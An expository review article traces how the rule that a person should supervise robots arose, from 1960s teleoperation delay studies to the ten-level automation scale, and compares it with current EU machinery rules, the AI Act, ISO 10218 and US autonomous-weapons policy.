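# The human-in-the-loop default in human-robot interfaces: origins, justifications and weaknesses

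## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop with a robot?

A human-robot interface is the set of displays and controls through which a person learns what a robot is doing and tells it what to do. Examples include a red stop button on a factory arm and a control room with maps and camera feeds from a dozen vehicles. The person, called the operator, may supervise, advise or drive the robot, on site or from far away. These interfaces differ from office software's because a robot takes up physical space. *Relation to Other Fields*, a chapter in a long review of human-robot interaction, identifies two design problems that result: a distant operator needs a usable picture of a place they cannot see, and people near the robot have to share space with it.

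Designers of human-robot interfaces often start from the rule that a person should always supervise the robot and be able to step in. People usually call this keeping a "human in the loop". The loop is the control loop, the cycle in which a machine measures its situation, compares it with a goal, acts, and measures again. In the strict sense, human-in-the-loop means that the robot's action depends on a person's input or approval. The designers' rule, the human-in-the-loop default, is looser. It requires only supervision, so a robot may work for a long time without anyone approving its actions.

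### One robot in a tunnel

How much control the person has varies widely, even within a single task such as searching a tunnel. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested robots on such searches in its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. Teams sent robots underground to look for backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins that stood for survivors. They scored a point for each object they identified correctly and placed within five metres of its true position. Only one person per team could direct the robots once they had gone in. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) contrasts this with the older practice for planetary rovers, in which a whole team of operators and scientists works with a single rover. According to *CERBERUS* (2022), a competing team's account of its system, the single-operator rule was meant to keep human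 intervention low and push the robots towards a high level of autonomy.

In teleoperation, a person drives a robot's movements directly from a distance. To send a four-legged robot into a tunnel, for example, the operator watches the camera picture and steers with a joystick, which leaves little attention for anything else. On the robots that Biggie, Rush and colleagues built at the University of Colorado, described in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), the joystick sent low-level velocity commands. Researchers still study teleoperation. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), pairs of people controlled a simulated ground robot and a drone to search for a radiation source. Some pairs shared an interface, in the same room or apart, and others sat together with an interface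 each. The simulation logged their collisions and false detections.

Under supervisory control, the operator sets a goal and monitors, while a computer on the robot closes the fast control loop. The operator clicks a point on the map instead of steering towards it. On the Colorado robots, the software compared the robot's heading with a point a fixed distance ahead on the planned path, turned to match, and slowed down near obstacles. The operator watches the robot's position and intended route and decides whether the goal still makes sense. The Colorado team had not planned for much of this at first. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), its earlier paper, describes how the operator at the first field event noticed that robots sometimes reported objects with the wrong type or location. The team then made its rigid design more flexible and added the joystick and manual goal points.

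In directed autonomy the robot plans and moves by itself, and the operator sets priorities or assigns tasks. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team led by the Australian research agency CSIRO did this. The operator could mark a region of the map for the robots to favour, or create a task such as "go to". The robots' software then compared bids for the task and gave it to the robot with the best position and equipment. The screen has to change because the operator now needs to understand a fleet. The Colorado display gave each robot's status in a word ("Exploring", "Home"), drew its goal and path on a merged map, and listed the objects it had found, each with a photograph and a confidence score. In the winning team, the operator called up a single robot's camera stream only for a closer look. *Team CERBERUS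 Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the operator went from telling each robot where to go and how to get there, at the first event, to coordinating a group later in the contest.

Full autonomy removes the operator's directions altogether. Robinson and colleagues included such runs in a field experiment that compared robots with and without an operator's direction. After launch, the operator could not steer a robot, even when they saw that it was stuck or heading for difficult ground. The driving was autonomous, but the mission as a whole still relied on people. The object detectors raised many false alarms, so the operator had to confirm detections before they counted, and a safety observer followed each robot, ready to press an emergency stop.

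Real missions mix these modes. In the Colorado team's one-hour prize run, the robots worked by themselves except for five interventions, meaning operator inputs that changed what a robot would otherwise have done. When a robot left radio range, it kept exploring, but the operator's map showed nothing new from it until the link came back.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers also use the phrase "human-on-the-loop" for an arrangement in which the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) uses two weapons to illustrate the difference between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. The Patriot antimissile system can select a target but will not engage it until a person confirms. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, finds, tracks and fires on threats once someone has switched it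 on, and has an abort button.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role, rather than by how close they are to the process. The test is whether the process would still produce an output if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but they can prevent, change or override those outputs. Baum and Laux call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

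Whether a human is in the loop depends on the process, so the question is too coarse when asked about a whole system. The tunnel operator was in the loop for object reports, because no report reached the scoring computer until the operator sent it, but was on the loop for exploration. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing.

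Emergency braking in the same car happens too fast for any driver to correct, so the driver is not on the loop in the usual sense. Baum and Laux call that usual sense synchronous, meaning that someone watches in real time and can act before the output takes effect. They distinguish it from asynchronous correction, where someone reviews logs and changes how the system behaves next time, and from anticipatory correction, where someone sets limits in advance, such as how sensitive the brakes should be. For correction to count as anticipatory, they require, among other things, that people can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits. Without such requirements, the category would seem to include ordinary engineering, since every design choice limits what a machine can later do. Most people take the default to mean synchronous correction. By that standard, a tunnel robot out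 of radio range has nobody on the loop for its movements, however attentive the operator at the entrance is.

Baum and Laux disagree that being in the loop is the stricter and safer of the two arrangements. Requiring a person to click "approve" for every output protects no one if they approve everything without looking. Baum and Laux describe effective oversight as a corrective role, in which the person must be prepared for the task, able to monitor, and in a position to reduce the risk substantially. They add that someone who helps to run a process may lose the critical distance needed to judge it.

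### The ten-level scale

An older approach describes human involvement by degree. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles, introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. The scale later became both a standard reference and a target of criticism. At level 1, a person does everything unaided. At level 5, in the later wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 10, the computer decides and acts, ignoring the person.

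Baum and Laux single out the step from level 5 to level 6 because the operator's role changes from approving the robot's actions to being able to stop them. In practice, this changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator has gone to fetch coffee, a level-5 robot waits indefinitely, while a level-6 robot proceeds.

In *Automation as alien*, an article on aviation, Sheridan (2014) uses a nine-step version of the scale and argues that staying in the loop is a matter of degree and that the real debate is about which level to use. This is compatible with the causal test as long as each function is rated separately, because an average would misdescribe functions that are at different levels. The tunnel robots were near level 5 for object reports, which the detector proposed and the operator approved. While the radio link held, their driving was closer to level 7 of Sheridan's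 version, at which the computer chooses an action, carries it out and informs the person.

### Three demands in one rule

The human-in-the-loop default combines three demands that are easy to confuse. A person must be present, either beside the robot or at a console, must monitor the robot continuously, and must have the authority to override it, which requires both permission and a working control.

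Actual arrangements often meet some of these conditions and not others. In Robinson and colleagues' autonomy runs, the operator was present but had no authority over the robots' movements. The safety observers on foot were present and watching, but had authority only to intervene to prevent harm. The Colorado operator had wide authority, including joystick control, but could monitor only the robots that the radio link reached.

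The phrase "human in the loop" is also used loosely in research on software, where there is no robot to watch. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They also find that the phrase merges several traditions: a person who prevents harm (from aviation), a person who authorises consequential actions (from autonomous weapons), and a person whose responses help train the system (from machine learning). So two engineers can agree that a product needs a human in the loop while having different jobs in mind for that person.

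In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write that effective oversight depends on what overseers can know about the system, what they can causally affect, whether they can keep their attention on the task, and what motivates them to do it. Authority to override the system supplies only the second, and being present guarantees none. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed a teaching chatbot's conversations for three months. The tutors' feedback went into the model only once in that time, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. This small study of a chatbot cannot settle how robot operators behave, but it shows that people with an official role in correcting a system can have very little visible effect on it.

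Evidence for or against one demand is therefore not evidence for or against the others. If a trial finds that robots locate more objects when an operator may redirect them, that is a reason to give operators that authority, but not to make them watch every robot every minute, because the useful redirections might come from an occasional look at the map. A comparison set up like that of Robinson and colleagues also could not measure the value of presence alone, since both kinds of run had an operator at the console and safety observers in the field. If a driverless test car crashes while its safety driver is looking away, the crash counts against relying on continuous monitoring but does not weaken the case for a stop button.

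Should a person always supervise a robot? If so, does the task require that person to be present, to monitor the robot continuously, to have the authority to override it, or some combination of these? What could designers use instead where supervision fails or makes the robot perform worse?

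## How did supervision become the standard prescription?

Supervision entered robotics in the 1960s as a way to cope with signal delay. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted an operator on Earth to be able to work a mechanical arm on the Moon, but an operator who steered every movement would spend much of the job waiting for delayed pictures. The engineers proposed putting a computer beside the arm to handle the small movements, leaving the operator with less to do. Over the next four decades, engineers and psychologists turned this arrangement into general advice about people and robots. They relied mostly on analogy and on the limits of computers at the time, and seldom tested whether a robot needed a supervisor.

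### The operator as a component

Before computers were small enough to put on a robot, a remote arm moved only when an operator moved it. In the 1940s, Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory began building "master-slave" manipulators for handling radioactive material. The operator stood outside a sealed cell and gripped a master arm, and a slave arm inside the cell copied the motion. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* recounts how electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the original tapes and cables. Closed-circuit television then let the operator sit any distance away. The better models also pushed back on the master arm when the slave arm met resistance, because the designers wanted the operator's hands to feel and work as if they were inside the cell.

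Control engineers analysed such machines by treating the person as another component of a feedback loop, whose response they could measure like a motor's. In a typical experiment, someone watched a target move across a screen and turned a control to follow it. The engineers fitted an equation, called a describing function, that approximated how the person converted the error they saw into a hand movement. With that equation they could predict whether the whole loop would settle or oscillate. NASA and its university partners devoted a session to describing functions at their third annual conference on manual control in 1967.

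Nobody in this tradition had to recommend keeping a human in the loop, because the machine had no other controller. The engineers wanted to know how well the loop worked with a person in it. Their experiments always included a person, so we can't learn from them whether a machine does better with one.

Long distances made this way of working difficult. When feedback arrives late, the operator corrects an error they have already corrected, overshoots, and then corrects the overshoot. James Adams of Stanford University added such a lag to a tracking task in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (1961), a study for NASA. His target followed a mixture of four sine waves, the fastest running at up to 16 cycles a minute, so it kept moving while the operator waited for feedback. The MIT experiments depended on using objects that stay still, such as a block on a table.

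### Move, wait, move again

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, used a simple arm that could move in two directions and close its jaws. Their subjects reached for and grasped a small block, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds between their movement and the arm's. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, compared simple tasks with complex ones. Ferrell found that people could manipulate objects accurately despite the delay, which some engineers had supposed would make remote manipulation impossible, and that most of them worked out the same method without being taught.

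In this method, the operator first moves the arm as far as they trust themselves to go without seeing the result. Engineers call this an open-loop move because no feedback guides it. The operator then keeps still for one full delay, until the picture shows where the arm has ended up. Finally, they make a correction and wait again. Because each correction starts from an up-to-date picture, the operator can be as precise as the task requires, but each correction adds another delay.

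Completion time therefore follows a simple rule:

T = T₀ + N × d

T is the time the task takes with delay, and T₀ is the time it takes without. N is the number of open-loop moves, and d is the delay between a command and the picture of its result. The original formula also included the operator's reaction time, set at 0.2 seconds, which is small enough to omit. An experimenter can measure T₀ and count N without a delay, then predict how long the task will take with the delay between Earth and the Moon.

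Suppose putting a block in a hole takes 20 seconds without delay and needs six moves. With a three-second delay, the job takes 20 + 6 × 3 = 38 seconds, almost twice as long. A narrower hole adds even more time because the operator needs more corrections. Ferrell found that the number of moves grew with the difficulty of the task, roughly as a simple statistical model predicted. Difficulty depends on how far the hand has to travel compared with how precisely it has to stop.

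Ferrell's arm was rudimentary, so it was unclear whether the rule would hold for the arms that laboratories used. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised, tested it on an Argonne manipulator that moved much like a human arm and hand. To create the delay, he used one recorder to tape the camera's picture and a second, 26.25 inches further along the same tape, to play it back 3.5 seconds later. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over an upright peg. They worked inside black drapes with white noise in their earphones so that they couldn't see the arm directly or hear it.

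Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay hurt performance most in the final positioning, which required the most precision. Black had only three subjects, and he chose short tasks because long ones tired people badly when the picture lagged. The rule is probably sound for short tasks with a block and a peg, but may be too optimistic for several hours of work. It also applies only when the surroundings stay still between moves, which is one reason latency is a different and harder problem for someone driving a car remotely through traffic.

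### A computer at the far end

Engineers can do little about the delay, d, because it depends on distance and the speed of light. They can save time by reducing N, which means making each command cover more of the job. To do this, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed, in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a remote machine "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base".

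They put the average delay for an arm on the Moon at 2.6 seconds, which they thought might be tolerable. The minimum for Mars was 188 seconds. With that delay, the 20-second job with six moves takes 1,148 seconds, or about 19 minutes. If the arm can carry out "pick up the block" and "put it in the hole" by itself, the operator sends two commands instead of six and the job takes under seven minutes. With a three-second delay, the same change shortens the job from 38 seconds to 26.

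Ferrell and Sheridan described the system as three loops. In the remote loop, a computer beside the arm reads the sensors and moves the arm towards a nearby goal. The supervisory loop runs through the operator, who sets goals from time to time, adjusts the machine, and can guide the arm directly if necessary. The local loop connects the operator to a second computer, at the operator's site, which holds a model of the distant arm so that the operator can try a command and see the predicted result at once.

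They also considered an independent robot, and gave two reasons for keeping a person. The first was versatility. When nobody can define the task in detail beforehand, a machine working alone would need the supervisor's goals and abilities, and no such machine existed. The second was computing power. They imagined a pair of jaws that had to move block A past block B on a ten-by-ten grid. The jaws can be open or closed in any of 100 positions, and each block can be in any of 100 positions, which gives 2 × 100 × 100 × 100, or two million, states to search. If a person first tells the machine to move B out of the way, the problem splits into two searches of 20,000 states each.

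In this example the operator does part of the planning before the arm moves and does not have to watch it work. Ferrell and Sheridan expected that a reliable remote machine would have "little need" to send back a complete picture of its surroundings, though they thought that a good deal of communication might be necessary when something went wrong. The modern default, by contrast, involves continuous monitoring. The computing argument is also weaker now, since searching two million states has become trivial.

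They wrote that supervisory control "will be necessary for effective remote manipulation" when the delay is long and nobody has defined the task in detail beforehand. They expected direct control to be fastest when the delay was short. To support this, they drew what they called a qualitative graph, with no measurements, of completion time against the share of decisions made by the machine.

Early experiments gave supervisory control moderate support. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) describes a simulation at MIT in which operators turned knobs to make a pair of jaws on a computer screen lift a block and put it in a narrow hole. After practice, they could also switch on three automatic routines, which grasped and lifted the block, lowered it while searching for the hole, or set it down and let go. The routines relieved the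 operators' eyes and attention more than they shortened the job, and operators needed more training to use them than to drive the jaws directly. In Ferrell and Sheridan's account of the same work, operators at first sent as many commands as before and did worse on the part that remained manual, because they used the help to make the task easier rather than to improve their score. When a routine had bugs, they kept calling up the display to check that it was still working.

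At the Stanford Research Institute, Hill and Bliss built a system with three increasingly automatic levels of supervisory control. They found that the most automatic level had an advantage both with a three-second delay and with none, so its benefits were not limited to coping with delay. Sheridan's history suggests this is because a robot arm may have to react faster than a distant person can, for instance to avoid dropping an object.

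All of these experiments compared a supervised machine with one that a person controlled by hand, so they are evidence for giving the machine more of the work. Nobody compared a supervised robot with the same robot working unsupervised, because in 1967 robots could do very little on their own.

### From remedy to principle

Designers could already draw on a separate field, human factors, to decide which jobs to leave to people. Human factors is the study of how to fit machines to their users, and it grew up in military laboratories during the Second World War. According to Sheridan, many of the scientists returned to universities and companies after the war and set up laboratories there. A 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts for the US National Research Council, included a short list of what people and machines each do better. According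 to the list, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once.

Designers used Fitts's list to give each function to whichever was better at it, the person or the machine. Applied to a robot, this rule makes the person something very like a supervisor, who judges while the machine executes. But the list compared people with the machines of 1951, and pattern recognition at least looks different now. Someone with good judgement also isn't necessarily good at watching a machine for hours in case judgement is needed. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object to dividing up the work at all.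 When a designer automates one part of a job, the other parts change because people now have to coordinate with the machine. They use earlier researchers' term, the "substitution myth", for the belief that a machine can take over a human activity without changing the rest of the work.

The 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank, the best-known text in the field, addressed the narrow problem of finding, recovering and handling objects under the sea. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and deaths among commercial divers in the North Sea were alarmingly common. A robot that could do the whole job alone would have been welcome, but Sheridan and Verplank wrote that they did not have "such devices or the understanding to build such devices". They suggested supervisory control and intermediate levels of automation to give operators some of the benefits in the meantime.

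That argument rests on the state of technology in 1978, and better technology could overturn it. But Sheridan and Verplank also predicted that even as computers took over some human functions, demands on other human functions would grow, so the need for good interaction between people and computers would "increase, not diminish". This was a reasonable guess, and events have partly confirmed it. The single operators in DARPA's tunnel contest needed richer displays once their robots could explore by themselves. However, the prediction is about the work of any people still involved, and it does not settle whether anyone has to be.

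By the early 1980s the idea had spread well beyond remote arms. In February 1983 the National Research Council brought nine specialists to Florida for two days to discuss research on supervisory control in power stations, aircraft and military command centres. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the resulting report edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), contains a much more absolute statement than anything in the 1967 article. The group concluded that supervisory control systems "can never be completely closed" because the human supervisor "must have the capability to set subgoals". In 1967 the person had set subgoals because the arm's computer was poor at finding them, but by now that role had become part of the definition of a proper system.

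The statement is easy to defend if it means only that people should decide what a machine is for, which they can do without staying to supervise it. It is doubtful if it means that someone has to choose every intermediate step, and the group had no experiment to support that reading. Sheridan and Hennessy describe researchers as "neophytes" in designing systems where a person oversees a computer, and admit that researchers know little about how best to divide functions between the two. They also observe that government and industry were adopting the technology whether or not the art and science of design were ready.

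### The pilot and the air traffic controller

Aviation supplied a moral argument for supervision that the engineering texts lacked. In 1991 Charles Billings, a NASA scientist, set out guidelines for what he called human-centred automation in aircraft. He argued that the pilot bears the final responsibility for the safety of the flight and so must be in command. To be in command, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed and able to monitor the automatic systems. Those systems must therefore behave predictably. Billings supported the later steps of this argument with accidents and incidents in which crews had lost track of what the automation was doing.

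The first link differs from the others because it describes how law and airlines assign responsibility. If a responsible pilot is on board, the other links follow quite naturally, and a cockpit that hides what the autopilot is doing is badly designed. The accidents that Billings used show what goes wrong when automation leaves a responsible person uninformed, but they don't show that every automated vehicle needs such a person. A warehouse robot has no captain, so a designer who applies the conclusion to it needs a separate reason to make a person responsible for it. The monitoring link also faced an objection from within the field, where the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with a monitoring job they are bad at.

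Robot designers took up this work around the turn of the century. In *Critical Considerations for Human-Robot Interface Development* (2002), Julie Adams complained that engineers usually built the robot first and added the interface at the end. Many called their interfaces "intuitive" without having tested them with any users. She advised engineers to identify their users, study those users' tasks, test prototypes early and keep testing. She also recommended drawing on human factors research into decision-making, workload, attention and error in cockpits, control rooms and chemical plants.

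Most of this is good advice whether or not a robot needs a supervisor. Adams introduces the supervisor through a comparison with air traffic controllers, who "act in a supervisory role" while they monitor the aircraft in their airspace. One could think of the aircraft as robots and the controllers as operators in charge of a large team. The comparison is useful for thinking about displays, but it is a flawed model for robots because every one of those aircraft has pilots in it. The controller gives instructions to people who can query them, refuse them in an emergency and fly the aircraft in the meantime. Research on controllers therefore comes from a system that already has human judgement on board each vehicle.

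Researchers hoped for largely autonomous robots with an operator "simply overseeing the overall system". Adams recommended that designers plan for this role, but she warned that the operator might become bored and inattentive. She said interface designers must take the operator's vigilance into account, and did not ask whether the operator should be there. Her evidence about robots was also thin, as she acknowledged. In her earlier study, students had controlled a team of mobile robots, and she cautioned against extending the results to soldiers or rescue workers.

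These texts differ in how much they prescribe and in what they offer as support.

| Text | What it prescribes | Support for having a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Fitts, 1951 | Give each function to whichever does it better | A comparison with the machines of the time |
| Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967 | Supervise a partly autonomous machine when delays are long and tasks open-ended | Delay experiments, and the limits of computers |
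| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Automate in part, with a person allocating and monitoring | No fully autonomous undersea robot existed |
| Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984 | The supervisor must be able to set subgoals | Expert discussion |
| Billings, 1991 | Keep the pilot in command, involved and informed | The pilot's responsibility, and accident reports |
| Adams, 2002 | Design around the operator's needs and limits | Assumed, by analogy with air traffic control |

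### How a table became a design rule

The ten-level scale of automation spread more widely than any other part of the 1978 report, but in a reduced form. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original was a three-page table. Beside each description were separate columns for what the person and the computer did, with arrows showing which steps depended on which. Later authors reduced this to ten one-line descriptions, nearly all of them about the computer. Readers of the short version could easily forget that the table described a person and a computer working together.

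Sheridan and Verplank had offered the levels for decisions about "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing and starting one action, but researchers then applied them to whole systems, including teams of people and robots. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with the vehicles in DARPA's Urban Challenge, a driverless-car race. A car that completed the course was fully autonomous at that task but could not go to the shop and buy groceries. A car that could follow a road but not cope with traffic was semi-autonomous in the race, though it would count as fully autonomous if its only task were to follow an empty road. A level describes a machine doing a particular task in a particular situation, so a single number for the machine means little.

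In the scale's original table, only the person can request options, and only the computer has to report what it has done. Johnson and colleagues infer from this that the person is always assumed to be the supervisor, who starts the activity and has an implied obligation to monitor it. A designer who picks a level from the table has therefore accepted a supervisor before weighing any alternatives. Yet the table contains no stop function, even though at level 6 the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which suggests that somebody is watching.

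In a 2000 article that Johnson and colleagues quote, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the scale's published levels "more seriously than were expected". A 2007 survey of human-robot interaction still described levels of autonomy as perhaps the most strongly human-centred use of the idea of autonomy. Johnson and colleagues find this odd, since a level measures how independent the robot is and gives little information about what the robot and the person need from each other. They also complain that the scale doesn't help designers choose a level, so a designer can only build one version, try it, build another and compare.

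Johnson and colleagues make a good case about the texts, which anyone can check against the 1978 table. It is harder to know how much harm the short version did, because they cite no count of robots that turned out worse for it. Their remedy is to list how the person and the robot depend on each other at each step of a task. When an operator approves an action, for example, the operator needs to know the robot's reasons and how confident it is, and the robot needs the approval. They expect this analysis to guide designers better than the usual question of how to "keep the human in the loop". The article only works through an example and does not test the analysis on a robot, but the analysis would at least show when a robot does not depend on its supervisor for anything.

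## What do current rules and companies require?

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will require many companies that sell self-driving machines in the European Union, for places such as warehouses and building sites, to give a remote operator a way to monitor and stop the machines. The regulation sets safety requirements for machinery and replaces a 2006 directive. It comes close to making the human-in-the-loop default law, but it does not require anyone to watch the machine continuously. Other current rules, and the companies that run driverless cars, also require less supervision than the default does.

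### Mobile machines in the European Union

The requirement covers "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machines with a mode in which they perform all their essential safety functions in the area where they travel and work "without permanent interaction of an operator". The regulation does not apply to ordinary motor vehicles, weapons, or machinery specially designed for military or police use, so driverless cars and armed robots fall outside it.

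Section 3.2.4 of the regulation's Annex III requires these machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. The regulation defines this as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can send the machine limited orders. The section does not define "where relevant". The manufacturer probably makes the first judgement, because elsewhere in the annex each safety requirement applies only if the machine presents the hazard in question, which the manufacturer determines in a risk assessment.

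The operator, whom the regulation calls the supervisor, must receive enough information to have "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The machine must also alert the operator to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need their intervention. This second duty is harder to meet, because a machine cannot warn of a danger it fails to detect.

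The operator can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. If a box falls in front of a robot carrying pallets, for example, the operator can look through a camera and halt the robot or send it to a parking bay, but cannot use the supervisory function to steer it round the box. Anyone who guides a machine by remote control counts as its "driver", and other rules apply. Remote-controlled machinery must, for example, stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected confirmation signal doesn't arrive in time. The EU's supervisor therefore has a much smaller job than the one in the older engineering texts. Sheridan and Hennessy's group had insisted that a supervisor must be able to set subgoals, but the only subgoal the EU's supervisor can set is moving the machine somewhere safe.

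The three commands may work only while the operator can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this condition also applies to the stop command, so an operator whose camera feed failed would lose the remote stop when they might want it. The drafters may have been relying on the machine to protect people in that case. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a remote order. The machine must also operate inside an enclosed, protected zone, or detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, or both.

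The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. A robot like the Colorado team's, which kept exploring after it left radio range, would probably fail this test. But Section 3.2.4 does not require anyone to look at the screen, and the words "non permanent" in the definition suggest that nobody has to. The regulation therefore requires that a supervisor have authority over the machine, limited to three commands, and be able to monitor it. It does not require continuous monitoring, or that anyone stay beside the machine or at a console.

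Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale, so robots without a supervisory function may remain common for years.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, describes human oversight in broader terms. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI that a product's safety depends on. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as amended in July 2026.

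The people assigned to this work must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Developers must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives developers considerable discretion.

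Article 14's firmest requirement is that overseers have authority. They must also be able to monitor the system, but the article does not specify how continuously they must do so or require them to be near it. A much stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. In Baum and Laux's terms, those two people are in the loop. Article 14 requires no comparable confirmation for a robot's movements.

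Most robots will not have to meet Article 14 directly. In July 2026 the European Union moved the machinery regulation into a group of laws whose products are largely exempt from the AI Act's own requirements, to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. According to Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect Article 14 and several other articles, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk products that remain directly under the Act, such as some medical robots, must comply from that date.

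For about a year and a half, an AI-driven warehouse robot will be subject to section 3.2.4 without any binding equivalent of Article 14. The Commission will also have to reconcile the two provisions. Article 14 lets a person override or reverse what a system does, whereas section 3.2.4 restricts the remote operator to stopping, starting and parking the machine. A broad power to override could weaken the rule that the machine always performs its own safety functions, unless the Commission excludes those functions from that power.

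### Factory arms, warehouses and homes

For factory robot arms, engineers work mainly from ISO 10218, a two-part standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the installation around it. The standard is voluntary in the EU, but companies have a strong reason to follow it. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, robots that follow it have been legally presumed since 7 September 2026 to meet the corresponding requirements of the outgoing machinery directive.

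The new edition is more explicit about what a robot must do to keep people safe. According to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025), the 2011 version of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20. Roberta Nelson Shea led the ISO group responsible for the standard and works for Universal Robots, a manufacturer, so she knows the text well but has an interest in the standard's success.

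Two of the mandatory functions stop the robot. The emergency stop ends all hazardous movement, typically when someone presses a red button. The protective stop does so when a protective device detects a problem, such as a person stepping through a light curtain. In IBF Solutions' examples, the default reliability grade is one step higher for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. This makes sense if the designers rely mainly on the sensors and treat the button as a backup. The robot must also have a reduced speed of no more than 250 millimetres per second.

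The enabling function, which the standard requires only under certain conditions, is its closest equivalent to a strict human-in-the-loop arrangement. The operator typically holds a switch while working near the arm, for instance to teach it a movement, and the robot stops if they let go. A mode selector separates this kind of work from automatic running. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the selector can be locked in each position, and each position allows only one mode of control or operation.

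A robot installation doesn't need a fence. Nelson Shea lists safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives. Where people and robots share a space, designers can limit the force and pressure of any contact to prevent injury, whether the arm pushes a hand aside or traps it. These protections work whether or not anyone is watching. ISO 10218 therefore requires a stop button so that people can stop the robot, but requires a person to be present only for particular tasks. Sensors do most of the continuous monitoring.

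ISO 10218 applies only where the public is excluded or unlikely to be present, which includes warehouses (ISO, 2025). It does not cover the risks from mobility when someone mounts an arm on a mobile platform, so an engineer who puts a picking arm on wheels can use the standard for the arm but needs other rules for those risks. In the EU, section 3.2.4 may be one of those rules.

ISO 10218 excludes consumer products, so it does not apply to a humanoid robot sold for housework. The EU machinery regulation excludes household appliances to the extent that certain other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment cover them. Whether the regulation's section 3.2.4 applies to a home humanoid therefore depends on how regulators classify the robot.

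If it does apply, it will create a privacy problem. In a home, a complete view of the working area includes the kitchen, perhaps the bedroom, and whoever is there. The section requires this view whenever the supervisory function is active, and forbids the machine to operate when that function is inactive. Read literally, this means the view must be available the whole time the robot is working, even if nobody looks at it. A manufacturer therefore could not protect residents by opening the camera feed only when the robot requests help. EU data protection law would still restrict what the company could do with the pictures, and the company would presumably have to justify giving a remote employee access to them.

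### A looser formula for weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, according to the department's summary. This central rule does not mention stop buttons or screens. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

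This formula requires authority over the decision to use force. A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon, so the formula does not in itself require anyone to be present, to monitor the weapon afterwards or to be able to interrupt it once it is moving. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It also argues that the term "loop" is misleading because it implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack.

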